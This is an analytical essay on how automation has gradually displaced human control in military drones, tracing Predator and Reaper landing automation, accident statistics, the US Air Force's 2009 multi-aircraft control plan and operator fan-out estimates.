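# Why autonomy creeps upward in human-supervised systems: increasing automation in military aircraft control

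## What it means to supervise an aircraft, and the claim that autonomy creeps upward

Autonomy creep is the gradual transfer of functions from a human supervisor to a machine, through steps that each look small and reasonable. It can happen in any human-supervised system that people keep improving. Military aviation has a long record of such steps. Pilots gave straight and level flight to the autopilot, and air forces now operate remotely piloted aircraft, which have no one on board and are controlled by a ground crew through a data link. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, writes that aviation has gradually delegated discrete functions to machines, and regards the result as help for the human operator, who keeps the final decision. Other writers see a drift toward autonomy that nobody has agreed to. Judging between these views requires some idea of what the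 functions are and what is left for a person who no longer performs them.

### Three tasks in one flight

Suppose a ground crew sends an uncrewed aircraft thirty kilometres to a bridge, watches a lorry parked there for an hour, and brings the aircraft home. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) divides this kind of work into three nested control loops. The innermost loop is guidance and motion, which includes holding airspeed, keeping the wings level in gusts and avoiding a stall. The next is navigation, which means reaching the bridge on time while avoiding no-fly zones and known threats. The outermost is management of the mission and the payload (the camera and any weapons). Someone has to judge whether this is the right lorry, whether to stay as the fuel runs down and, if the aircraft is armed, whether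 to fire. Monitoring the health of the engine and other systems is a further job, done alongside the others with whatever attention remains.

The outer loops depend on the inner ones, since a stalled aircraft will not reach the bridge. Flying by hand also takes attention that the crew needs for the camera. Cummings and her co-authors cite many crashes of the Predator, an American surveillance drone that later carried missiles, as examples of what happens when operators attend to the loops in the wrong order.

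Even so, a designer can automate each loop separately. An autopilot can hold height and heading while a person steers towards the bridge. If the crew enters a list of waypoints, the computer can fly the whole route while a person works the camera. The machine can also take over part of the outer loop, even with a full crew on board. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) quotes a navigator who bombed Iraq in a B-52 in the first Gulf War and who said that the navigation computer opened the bomb doors and released the weapons.

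Automation nevertheless usually starts with the inner loops and moves outward, and Mary Cummings, the engineer who led the 2007 study, has offered a reason. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she ranked tasks by whether they rely on skill, rules, knowledge or expertise. Skills are fairly easy to automate given good sensors, and expertise under uncertainty is the hardest. Keeping an aircraft stable is a skill, while judging the lorry takes knowledge, and in 2007 she and her colleagues held that automation in general could not reason that way. If the ranking is right, automation should spread outward through the loops and slow down as it nears the decision to fire.

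### What is left for the supervisor

In supervisory control, a human sets goals and monitors while a computer runs the inner loops that steer the aircraft from moment to moment. The two exchange commands and feedback intermittently. By 2007, according to Cummings and colleagues, every uncrewed aircraft in the US inventory operated at some level of supervisory control. The open question for these aircraft is how much the supervisor still does.

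Military writers describe a person's role in supervising a machine in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if the machine needs approval for each action, on the loop if the person can watch and intervene, and out of the loop if the person has no part while the action happens. For example, if an aircraft is watching a lorry that drives off, its software may propose to follow. With the operator in the loop, the aircraft stays where it is until the operator agrees, whereas with the operator on the loop, it follows the lorry unless the operator objects within a set time. Engineers call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception.

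Asking for consent takes the operator's attention every time, and an operator with several aircraft may get more requests than they can handle. A veto requires attention only when something is wrong, but it works only if the operator notices. It also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

Noticing depends on situational awareness, which has three levels in the standard definition by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. The first is perceiving what is happening, for instance that the fuel is at forty per cent and the lorry is moving. The second is understanding what it means, such as that forty per cent is barely enough to get home in this headwind. The third is foreseeing what comes next, which here is that the aircraft must turn back in ten minutes, just as the lorry enters a town. An operator can have the first level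 without the others, and see all the numbers on the screen without realising that a decision is due. People who have only been monitoring tend to respond more slowly and less well when they must take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Scales of automation and their critics

The best-known scale for measuring how far functions have moved from person to machine comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the wording that later became standard, it has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2, 3 and 4 the computer presents all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves (human in the loop), and at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts (human on the loop).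 From level 7 upward the computer acts without waiting. It reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it does everything and ignores the person.

A single number hides a good deal. Twenty-two years later Sheridan returned to the problem with two co-authors. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level. Combined with the three control loops, the stages give a fuller picture of who does what on the flight to the bridge:

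| Task | Acquire information | Analyse it | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the aircraft stable | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Navigate to the bridge | Computer | Computer | Crew chooses the route | Computer flies it |
| Manage the mission | Crew points the camera | Software marks vehicles, crew identifies the lorry | Crew | Crew |

Cummings objects to numbered levels because they lead people to look for the one level an aircraft is at. She told the 2018 workshop that her engineering students take the scale literally and, when told that there is a level five, set out to design to it. In practice, one mission involves several levels, which change with the function and the phase of flight. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, took a similar view in a 2012 study. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* (2014), the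 board found that the division of work between people and software may vary with the phase of the mission and the level of command.

Military definitions of "autonomy" differ. Birkeland (2018) explains in *The Concept of Autonomy and the Changing Character of War* that, in the American and NATO view, a process is autonomous if it runs without the crew starting it or stepping in. British doctrine reserved the word for a system that can understand higher-level intent and choose its own course of action. Some people would call a computer that steadies an unstable aircraft autonomous, but it falls far short of the British definition, as did every weapon in service when Birkeland wrote. A historian would therefore find autonomy spreading for decades under the American and NATO definition but none under the British one. It is safer to ask which function moved from person to machine, at which stage,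 and whether the person could still approve or stop it.

### Singer's argument from exceptions

Peter W. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, made the best-known version of the argument that autonomy creeps upward. During several years of interviews with soldiers and robot makers for his book *Wired for War*, he kept hearing that people would always be in the loop. He argued that the military was already making exceptions, each for a sensible reason.

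One reason autonomy increases is staffing. Removing the pilot saves no salaries if the aircraft needs a full crew on the ground, and it may need more people than before. *Designing Autonomous Systems for Warfighters* (Galdorisi, 2016) cites an Air Force estimate that it takes about 168 people to operate a Predator and 180 to operate its larger successor, the Reaper. The military saves on staff only when one person supervises several aircraft, but people do this badly. In research that Singer reports, operators' performance fell by half on average when they moved from one aircraft to two. The remedy is to automate more of each aircraft's work so that it needs less supervision.

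If a robot cannot fire without permission, an enemy can stop it from firing by cutting the link that carries the permission. Officers told Singer that they disliked taking people out of the loop, but that there had to be a backup plan for a machine "fighting blind". A lost link, which means that an uncrewed aircraft's data link has failed or been jammed, therefore becomes a second exception.

Even with a perfect link, a human may not have time to respond. Singer's example is C-RAM, a defensive system that shot down rockets and mortar rounds in Iraq and Afghanistan without human command. Robot makers had also built machines that automatically found a sniper and put a laser on him, and one officer observed that the same machine could technically fire a bullet instead. People find shooting back more acceptable than shooting first. In a 2015 speech that Galdorisi quotes, Deputy Secretary of Defense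 Robert Work said that the decision to use lethal force should belong to people alone, but added that under attack at machine speeds "we want to have a machine that can protect us".

Singer argues that exceptions accumulate because a good record makes the next one easier to grant. He quotes the editor John Tirpak as saying that once robots have shown that they find the right targets, "machines will be trusted". The human ends up as what the retired Army colonel Thomas Adams called "a supervisor who serves in a fail-safe capacity".

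The three reasons are persuasive partly because they are independent. An unjammable link would not solve the staffing problem, and a larger crew would not have more time to stop a mortar round. The argument also needs its last step, that success with one function leads commanders to give up another, because a rule can have three exceptions without gaining more. This step is weaker. Singer supports it with a magazine editor's prediction and does not show a case in which it happened. The Phalanx, the gun at the center of C-RAM, even suggests the opposite. Land-based versions in Iraq had made more than 100 intercepts by 2010, yet in 2014, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted, Pentagon policy still explicitly approved such weapons for defending crewed sites against sudden or massed attack, and questions about offensive use remained open. Singer's two accidents, involving the cruiser USS Vincennes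 in 1988 and Patriot missile batteries in 2003, are evidence that crews defer to computers, which can happen without any new transfer of authority.

### The Pentagon's stated aim

Two years after Singer's essay, the Pentagon published a plan that resembled the slope he had described. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) sets out a vision of uncrewed systems working with crewed ones while "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making required". Galdorisi credits the sentence to the next edition, but it appears in this one. The reasons closely match Singer's. More autonomy would reduce the burden on manpower, reliance on full-time high-speed links, and decision time.

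The next edition, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014), which the Pentagon released in December 2013, continues in the same direction, describing research as moving from automatic systems that require human control towards autonomous ones that decide and react without human interaction. Saving money had become a stronger motive. Personnel were the department's largest single cost, and one instruction for future systems was to "Take the 'man' out of unmanned". Most American uncrewed aircraft already landed themselves, and the department said they did so more accurately than human pilots, with fewer accidents and less training. The operator's role had been reduced to supervising the landing and cancelling it if necessary.

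The same document also describes limits on autonomy. It states that armed uncrewed systems of the day used lethal force only after a human had decided to use it and chosen the target, and it promises careful thought about which functions suit which level of automation. A 2018 successor put safety functions such as collision avoidance first, "robotic wingmen" for piloted aircraft next and nearly autonomous teams last, according to Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018). The Defense Science Board, which advised the Pentagon, did not share the emphasis on removing people. It held that the true value of uncrewed systems lay in extending human capability rather than directly replacing humans.

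Even if the department meant to reduce human control, "creep" may still be the right word, depending on how the steps came about. An increase in autonomy is planned if someone with the authority to decide named the end state beforehand and considered what the supervisor would still be able to do there. If people decided each step on its own merits and nobody decided on the total, the increase is drift. The roadmaps are good evidence of intention, but a general aim to use fewer people is not a decision about any particular function, so an aircraft programme can drift even while following a plan. Drift can also happen without any change to the rules, for example when a crew that must approve every action stops checking before it approves.

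### Four predictions

The claim that autonomy creeps upward is vague enough to fit almost any history of technology, but it can be split into four predictions that particular cases could contradict.

The claim predicts that functions pass from the person to the machine and do not come back. A function that people took back and kept would count against it. The 2013 roadmap contains a possible example in LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon intended to search for mobile targets and destroy them by itself. Later work on the concept added a human controller who could redirect it or abort the attack. Adjustable autonomy is another possible exception. In a 2009 plan, the Air Force promised that people would keep the ability to change the level of autonomy, and Birkeland expects commanders to set it to suit the situation. The prediction fails if they lower the level as readily as they raise it, but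 survives if they only ever raise it.

*Each step has a local reason*, such as a run of crashes, a shortage of pilots or a jammed link. A step that officials took to meet a general target for autonomy, rather than to solve an operating problem, would count against this prediction. This prediction is the easiest to satisfy because officials can supply a reason for any step afterwards, so reasons written down before the change deserve more weight.

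*Each step makes the next easier.* Supporting this prediction requires evidence of a connection between the steps, because one change can follow another without being related to it. The connection may be trust earned by the earlier function, equipment that the later one reuses, or manual skills that have faded so far that going back is difficult. A function that stayed automatic for decades while related functions stayed manual would count against the prediction, as would a step whose failure made the next one harder to approve.

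*The supervisor's awareness declines.* Cummings and colleagues list loss of situational awareness among the possible drawbacks of automation, along with complacency and fading skill. Visser, by contrast, believes autopilots extend the operator's endurance and enhance awareness. The two views may be compatible. A crew freed from flying by hand could know more about the lorry but less about the state of the aircraft, and would discover what it had missed only when the autopilot failed. The fair test is therefore how well the supervisor understood the newly automated function when it mattered. If supervisors understood it as well as they had before the change, and could take it over in time, that would be evidence against the prediction.

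## Predator and Reaper: from hand-flown landings to automatic ones

For more than twenty years, Air Force pilots landed the Predator, and later the larger Reaper, by hand from a ground station. The Air Force then began to automate the Reaper's landings. The American drones that came before the Predator had needed less piloting than it did, so this change is not a simple case of autonomy creeping upward.

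### Preprogrammed drones over China and Vietnam

In 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane, and the capture of its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, wrecked a summit meeting. The Air Force and the intelligence agencies then adapted a jet-powered target drone to carry cameras (Ehrhard, 2010, *Air Force UAVs*). The result, the Lightning Bug, flew over China from August 1964 and later over Vietnam. According to *Inside Vietnam's Forgotten Drone War*, it separated from a DC-130 transport in mid-air, followed preprogrammed checkpoints while taking photographs, and came down by parachute. The DC-130's crew had some control over it after launch, but planners set most of the route beforehand. One version, which first flew in combat in March 1967, took evasive action by itself. It made a hard right turn when its receiver detected an approaching missile, according to Trench Art's *To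 Save Crews from Deadly Missiles Over Vietnam*.

Preprogramming worked badly at first. The first seven missions over China produced two reels of film, and most of the flights strayed from their routes. The D-21, a much faster drone with fully autonomous flight controls, did worse. On its first operational flight, in November 1969, the guidance failed. With no pilot on board or on the ground to turn it round, it flew on across China until it ran out of fuel somewhere over Siberia.

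Around 1970, better radio links offered a different solution. If an aircraft could send back live pictures, its pilot could sit on the ground and still adapt to what happened. Ehrhard credits much of the interest in this idea to John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, who flew radio-controlled models as a hobby. Engineers began to call such aircraft "remotely piloted vehicles". The Lightning Bug had left the Air Force inventory by 1980 (Whitmore, 2017, *Lightning in a Bottle*). The Predator, which first flew in 1994, descended from a separate 1980s project called Amber and had a pilot at the controls on the ground.

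In that respect the Predator was a step back toward human control. It is weak evidence against the prediction that functions do not return to people, because nobody took a task away from a Lightning Bug and gave it to a pilot. The Air Force dropped one aircraft and years later bought another for a different job, watching a place for hours instead of photographing it in passing. The Lightning Bug also had no runway landing to automate. Even so, the episode shows that new technology does not always favour autonomy, since a better data link makes more human control possible.

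### How a crew flew a Predator

Of the five main American military drones in service in 2004, only the Predator had controls like those of a crewed aircraft. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) describes a pilot in a ground station with a joystick, rudder pedals and a forward-looking camera that covered 30 degrees. An autopilot could hold a setting or follow waypoints during the long stretch between takeoff and landing. The pilot therefore flew by hand mainly during takeoff and landing, moving the stick while watching the runway through the camera.

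Two crews shared each combat flight. The mission crew usually sat in the United States and controlled the aircraft by satellite. According to Whitmore, a pilot waited two seconds to see the aircraft respond to an input. At the Predator's cruising speed of 70 knots, it travels about 70 metres in that time. The delay matters little at altitude with the autopilot on, but close to the runway, a pilot who sees no response to a correction may add another and then have to undo both. The Air Force avoided the delay by stationing a launch and recovery crew near the runway with a direct radio link. This crew took off, handed the aircraft to the mission crew and took it back for the landing.

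Even the local crew lacked much of what a pilot on board would notice. In *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (2006), Williams lists delayed feedback, poor images, a small field of view and a general lack of sensory cues. A pilot in the cockpit feels the aircraft sink, hears the engine change pitch and sees the ground move at the edge of vision, all without deliberately searching for these cues. A remote pilot has to look for the same information on a screen, one item at a time.

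The Predator's screens did not make up for the loss. An Air Force analysis that Williams summarises found fault with how they displayed attitude (pitch and bank) and engine speed. Some symbols became hard to read when the data link was weak. Audible warnings were insufficient or absent, a serious flaw when the pilot cannot hear the engine.

Pilots of two older drones, the Army's Hunter and the Navy's Pioneer, avoided the camera problem by working beside the runway, where they could see the whole aircraft directly. They used a control box like a model-aircraft hobbyist's. But left and right on the stick were reversed whenever the aircraft flew toward them, as it does when landing.

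### Accident rates and what they count

These aircraft crashed often. The military's most serious accident category, Class A, covered accidents that destroyed an aircraft, caused a death or permanent total disability, or did at least $1 million of damage. In *Birds of Prey* (2007), Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues studied all 30 Class A accidents involving Air Force Predators up to September 2006. They also cite rates for other drones from an earlier review. *The Unmanned Tipping Point*, a 2010 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine by two Northrop Grumman employees, gives figures for the first years of service.

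| Aircraft | Period | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | Early service | 363 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Pioneer | To September 2003 | 334 | Nullmeyer and colleagues |
| Hunter | Before 1996 | 255 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Hunter | To September 2003 | 55 | Nullmeyer and colleagues |
| Predator | First six years | 43 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
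| Predator | Fiscal years 1997–2003 | 23 (Class A) | Nullmeyer and colleagues |
| Predator | Fiscal years 2004–2006 | Under 11 (Class A) | Nullmeyer and colleagues |
| Predator | 2009–2014 | 4.79 (Class A) | Air Force figures |
| Reaper | 2009–2014 | 3.17 (Class A) | Air Force figures |

The Air Force as a whole had slightly under two Class A accidents per 100,000 hours. New aircraft tend to crash more often, and Nullmeyer and colleagues found that the Predator's early record resembled that of the F-16 fighter in its first years. Commanders also took risks with drones that they would not have taken with a crew on board.

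The rows are not strictly comparable. Some analysts counted only Class A accidents, others included damage of as little as $20,000, and others did not specify. The damage threshold for Class A also rose from $1 million to $2 million in fiscal year 2010, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement*. The typical Class A landing accident was a bounce that broke the landing gear and the camera turret, and some of these would probably not have counted as Class A under the new threshold.

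Landing accidents per flight hour are also a poor measure of how safely an aircraft lands, because an aircraft that makes longer flights lands less often per hour. A Pioneer could fly for up to five hours, so 100,000 flight hours meant at least 20,000 landings. If a Predator flight lasted 20 hours, the same total meant only 5,000.

### What caused the crashes

Estimates of the share of uncrewed aircraft accidents due to human error differ widely. The Defense Science Board put it at 17 per cent in 2004, while Williams found human factors in 67 per cent of the Predator accidents he reviewed that year. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Williams included accidents in which a poor display or alarm misled the crew, but under a narrower definition those might count as equipment problems.

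The causes also changed over time. Nullmeyer and colleagues divided the 30 Predator accidents into two equal groups. In the 15 up to September 2003, investigators attributed six to operators and nine to equipment or maintenance. In the next 15, they attributed 12 to operators, but flying hours had more than doubled. The published rates and counts imply about nine operator-error accidents per 100,000 hours in both periods, even though the Air Force was training new crews quickly and at least half of the new camera operators came straight from basic training. The rate for all other causes fell from about 14 to about 2. The numbers are small, but they suggest that engineers fixed the aircraft while the crews' error rate stayed about the same.

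More than two thirds of the 30 accidents began in the middle part of the flight, where the aircraft spent most of its time, and a minority happened during landing. Pilots still had trouble near the ground. All the Class A landing accidents happened in the last three years of the study, as the number of crews more than doubled. Investigators often mentioned misjudged height or speed, and oscillations that the pilots' own corrections made worse. Some pilots also continued a poor approach when they should have gone around.

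Other accidents happened because crews were mistaken about whether the autopilot was on. The Predator's main flight display did not show this. While the autopilot was on, the stick had no effect, and the pilot needed about seven seconds to switch it off through four menus. In an accident involving a Hunter, a maintenance worker had switched off the autopilot and forgotten to restore it. The pilot beside the runway, who did not use the autopilot, took off normally and handed over to a colleague in the ground station. The colleague assumed that the autopilot was working and did not notice the aircraft descending until it was too late to save it.

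Handovers of control caused trouble on nearly every type of drone. During one, a Predator crew did its checklist out of order and turned off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. On the Army's Shadow, a small surveillance drone, a crew sent a command to stop the engine of an aircraft that had already crashed. The damaged aircraft never received the command, and the software held it and sent it to the next Shadow the crew took over, which also crashed.

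These cases give only partial support for automation. They came from a mixture of human and automatic control, so removing the human's part would prevent some of them, but so would a light that showed when the autopilot was on. Williams recommended displays that would show the receiving crew how the aircraft was set up, and a link that would automatically match the two stations' settings.

### Landing by hand and landing by computer

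The Army took a different course from the Air Force with its own derivative of the Predator, the Sky Warrior, which it renamed the Gray Eagle. It had ordered 132 of them by 2010. The Gray Eagle takes off and lands automatically, and its operators are enlisted soldiers instead of trained Air Force pilots. The Army already had experience with automatic landing from the Shadow, a drone that took off from a launcher. A landing system guided the Shadow down, usually without any action by the operator. The operator could not see the landing, either directly or through the aircraft's sensors, so an observer outside had to report that the aircraft was down before the operator stopped the engine.

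The Air Force's own Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft that flies above most air defences, went further in automation. It has no stick, and its crew commands it with a keyboard and mouse. Planners program the whole flight in advance, from taxi to landing, and the crew mostly monitors. The aircraft can also divert to another airfield on its own, following fixed rules. Two employees of Northrop Grumman, which makes the aircraft, reported that it had landed after engine failures and lost communication links without further input from a pilot.

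Much of the human work therefore moved from the flight to the weeks before it. Writing and checking a mission plan took three to five weeks, and mistakes in it could stay hidden until the aircraft acted on them. In December 1999 a Global Hawk landed at an alternate airfield because of a temperature problem, and the crew told it to taxi. A rule in the planning software set the speed to 155 knots between any two waypoints that differed enough in height. The rule was intended for descents, but two points on the taxi route also met the condition, and the crew did not know that the plan contained that speed. The aircraft accelerated as programmed, failed to make a turn and ran off the runway.

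Williams's 2004 review makes it possible to set the causes side by side:

| Aircraft | Who or what landed it | Accidents reviewed | Involving human factors | Pilot errors in landing | Failures of the landing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | Pilot beside the runway | 32 | 15 | 7 | None fitted |
| Pioneer | Pilot in sight of the aircraft | 239 | 68 | 46 | None fitted |
| Predator | Pilot using a camera | 12 | 8 | 1 | None fitted |
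| Shadow | Computer | 24 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Global Hawk | Computer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Automatic landing removed pilots' landing errors but did not eliminate landing accidents. On the Shadow, failures of the landing system played a part in a quarter of all accidents, slightly more than the share involving pilots' landing errors on the Hunter or the Pioneer. The table does not give the number of landings, so it cannot show whether the computer landed as badly as the pilots did. If the Shadow crashed much less often overall, a quarter of its accidents could be a small number per landing.

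The comparison also does not isolate the effect of automation. The Shadow weighed 330 pounds and cost $325,000, while a Global Hawk weighed more than 26,000 pounds and cost $20 million. A Global Hawk flew a route that planners had settled weeks before, whereas a Predator crew might have to change targets at short notice or fire a missile. Crew training and the thoroughness of accident investigations also differed. The Army had only recently begun to classify its drones as aircraft, and had previously investigated their accidents in the same way as ground vehicle accidents.

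Comparing the Predator with the Reaper is a better test of how much landing automation matters, because the same company makes both and Air Force pilots landed both by hand from 2009 to 2014. The Reaper's accident rate was still a third lower. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, an article in the Air Force safety magazine *Torch*, gives one likely reason, that the Reaper has backup systems like those of a crewed aircraft. The Predator's rate fell from 23 to under 5 while pilots still landed it by hand. The higher damage threshold makes the later figure look better, but sturdier equipment and better training could evidently prevent many accidents without automatic landing. The most direct test would compare accidents per landing on the Reaper before and after automation.

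### Automatic takeoff and landing on the Reaper

Automatic takeoff and landing came to the Reaper gradually and later than expected. General Atomics announced that the Air Force had completed the first automatic landing on 7 August 2018 and the first automatic takeoff two days later (Defense.info, *Progress on MQ-9 Block 5 Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, 2018). Airforce Technology expected the system to enter service in the second half of 2019, but operational test pilots did not fly it until February 2021. In *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*, Rio Rosado (2021) describes the pilot's part as starting a planned flight profile and monitoring it. Staff still had to do some of the work of landing in advance, by designing an approach pattern that avoided the mountains around Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

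Accidents were only part of the reason given for the change. In 2018 the company promised that the system "greatly increases the autonomy, flexibility, combat effectiveness and safety" of the Reaper, and said it would also make deployment less burdensome. By 2021 the Air Force was emphasising deployment. It wanted to send fewer people to forward bases, keep more of them out of danger and spread its aircraft over many small airfields to make them harder for an enemy to target. Rio Rosado's account does not mention landing accidents as a reason. The Air Force had a practical purpose, as the argument about creep predicts, but the company also presented autonomy as a benefit in itself.

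The sequence of changes better supports the claim that one step makes the next easier. While a pilot flew the landing by hand, the satellite delay made a local crew necessary. Once an onboard computer made the quick corrections, the delay mattered much less. In 2020 General Atomics demonstrated a landing under satellite control at an airfield with no ground station, along with higher limits for crosswind and landing weight, according to ASDNews' *GA-ASI Demos Automatic Takeoff and Landing Enhancements* (2020). On 8 July 2021 a crew at Creech used the satellite link to land a Reaper at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico and take off again, with no aircrew at the airfield to fly it. Until then, every Reaper landing had needed a specialised crew at the airfield, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* (2021). Removing the crew at the runway was a larger change than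 automating the final approach, and depended directly on it.

The Air Force then used the system in more demanding settings. In 2022 it moved a Reaper from Hawaii to Guam and on to Palau. *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a July 2023 exercise in which student crews landed two Reapers in North Dakota. That deployment took ten people and a pallet and a half of gear, while earlier ones had required about 55 maintainers, ground control stations and other equipment. Alert 5 reports an automatic takeoff and landing in a combat zone without a local crew, also during an exercise.

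### Landing crews, manual skill and the way back

Automation reduced the need for launch and recovery crews, but a distant crew still has to supervise the landing for safety. Some work on the ground also passed to other people. In North Dakota, two avionics technicians had learned to help with satellite-controlled launches and recoveries and to do inspections that crew chiefs normally do.

Distant mission crews, who used to hand the aircraft over before it landed, are now more involved in the landing. They can follow the approach on their screens and may be able to call it off, but the picture reaches them late and they have none of the physical cues that would warn a pilot on board. They could therefore judge well whether an approach looks safe and still have no chance to correct an error in the last two seconds.

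Automation affects manual skill less here than it would in an airline. By 2007 the basic Predator course already qualified crews only for the middle part of the flight, and pilots learned to take off and land later, if they needed to. Most of the skill therefore belonged to a specialised group, which automation makes smaller. In 2021 the Air Force told launch and recovery crews to expect fewer deployments. By 2023 every Reaper student was qualifying on the automatic system in a simulator, and the training wing planned to have all of them qualify in real flight. This would increase the number of crews who knew how to supervise a landing, even as fewer regularly practised flying one.

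The Air Force could return the fleet to hand-flown landings for as long as it maintains enough trained landing crews and ground stations with direct radio links to the aircraft. MilitaryLeak's *US Air Force Untethered MQ-9 Reaper Demonstrates Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability* (2021) reports that the July 2021 test included a backup radio link at Holloman in case of an emergency. The ten-person deployment saves effort by leaving the landing crew and most of its equipment at home, and the Air Force could not get them to a remote airstrip while a Reaper was on its final approach. If the automatic system failed on the way to such an airfield, the distant crew could try to reach a base with a landing crew, or land by hand over the satellite link with its two-second delay.

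## One operator for several aircraft: the US Air Force plan of 2009

Automatic landing removed the need for a Reaper crew at the runway, but every aircraft still had its own pilot for the rest of the flight. Multi-aircraft control, in which one operator is responsible for several uncrewed aircraft at once, would reduce staffing further. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) proposed to introduce it in steps, starting with automatic takeoff, landing and transit. The Air Force had a strong motive, a schedule and some experience of the idea in combat. Yet in 2014 it still considered multi-aircraft control suitable only under narrow conditions. Autonomy did not rise as planned, which makes the case a useful test of the claim that it creeps upward.

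### The pilot shortage

The Air Force counts its drone operations in combat air patrols, each of which keeps an aircraft over an area around the clock. By 2009 the number of Predator patrols had risen by more than 520 per cent since the start of the war on terror. The U.S. Air Force wanted 50 Predator and Reaper patrols by 2011, as well as a few by the larger Global Hawk. It estimated how many people its drone force would require:

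| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Pilots | 1,650 |
| Sensor operators, who aim the cameras | 1,440 |
| Mission intelligence coordinators | 900 |
| Staff who process, analyse and distribute what the aircraft collect | 5,300 |
| Maintainers | 5,500 |
| Operators of small drones | 680 |

The Air Force gave the total as nearly 15,000, although these rounded figures add up to about 15,500. The total probably leaves out the operators of small drones, most of whom flew them in addition to another job.

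The estimate works out at roughly 30 pilots per patrol. Crews work in shifts, and a patrol often occupies two aircraft at once because the replacement has to set out hours before it takes over. The Air Force was already about 100 pilots short in 2009, and it wanted more than 1,100 crews within three to five years. It had been taking experienced pilots from crewed aircraft, who needed only about three months of extra training, but the drone force had grown too fast for this to continue.

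To address the shortage without automation, the Air Force was testing a separate training course for drone pilots, which would end its dependence on the schools for crewed aircraft. It also expected multi-aircraft control and autonomy to solve many of its staffing problems. The shortage is the kind of practical reason for more autonomy that the argument about creep predicts, and the Air Force recorded it before the change.

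### What the plan would automate

The first functions on the Air Force's list were takeoff, landing and transit, which is the flight between the base and the target area. The aircraft would follow preprogrammed logic, but could change course on its own to avoid bad weather or other traffic. Each aircraft could spend several hours a day in transit, with a pilot at the controls throughout. Automating these phases would free pilots without letting the aircraft decide what to watch or attack.

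The U.S. Air Force intended to introduce multi-aircraft control by the end of fiscal year 2010. Improved ground stations would let one pilot and four sensor operators control up to four Predators or Reapers during "benign operations". Four ordinary crews have four pilots and four sensor operators, so the new arrangement would take five people instead of eight. It would need three fewer pilots, but each camera would still have its own operator. For transit, the Air Force expected to cut the number of operators by up to 40 per cent.

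The plan describes this first version as keeping a "man in the loop". But a pilot with four aircraft can give full attention to only one at a time, and is at best on the loop for the other three. The Air Force forecast that people would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions", and that one pilot would direct a swarm of aircraft that coordinated with one another. The last phase, from 2025 to 2047, included automatic target engagement.

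The Air Force expected trust in the machines to grow gradually. It left political and military leaders to decide whether machines could make lethal decisions, and wanted them to settle the ethics soon "rather than allowing the development to take its own path". The planners were therefore aware of the danger of drift, even as they proposed a large increase in autonomy. They wrote less about how well one pilot could understand four aircraft at once.

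### Estimating fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can manage, estimated from how long each can run alone. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) divides a vehicle's time into three parts. Neglect time (NT) is how long the vehicle can operate acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator spends on it per intervention. Wait time (WT) is how long the vehicle needs help but does not get it, for example because the operator is busy or has not noticed the problem.

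Suppose an operator has just finished dealing with one aircraft. It will run alone for a period of NT, during which the operator can turn to others. Each of these takes up IT + WT, so the operator can fit in NT/(IT + WT) of them before the first aircraft needs attention again. Adding the first aircraft gives the formula:

**vehicles = NT/(IT + WT) + 1**

The following example uses invented numbers:

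| Situation | NT | IT | WT | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 180 s | 30 s | 0 s | 7 |
| Some waiting | 180 s | 30 s | 30 s | 4 |
| More autonomous aircraft | 360 s | 30 s | 30 s | 7 |
| More autonomous aircraft, but the operator loses track of them | 360 s | 30 s | 90 s | 4 |

With no waiting, the operator can serve six other aircraft while the first runs alone for 180 seconds, making seven in all. Waiting 30 seconds for each aircraft doubles the time it takes up and reduces the total to four. An engineer might respond by making the aircraft more autonomous. If each can run alone for twice as long, the operator can again handle seven.

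However, the operator now sees each aircraft half as often. After six minutes, the fuel has fallen, the lorry under the camera has moved, and the operator has dealt with several other aircraft. If relearning each situation raises the wait to 90 seconds, the operator can again handle only four aircraft. To get back to seven, each aircraft would have to run alone for 12 minutes, four times as long as at the start, and the operator would know even less about it on returning. In this example, autonomy rises repeatedly to offset the effects of earlier increases.

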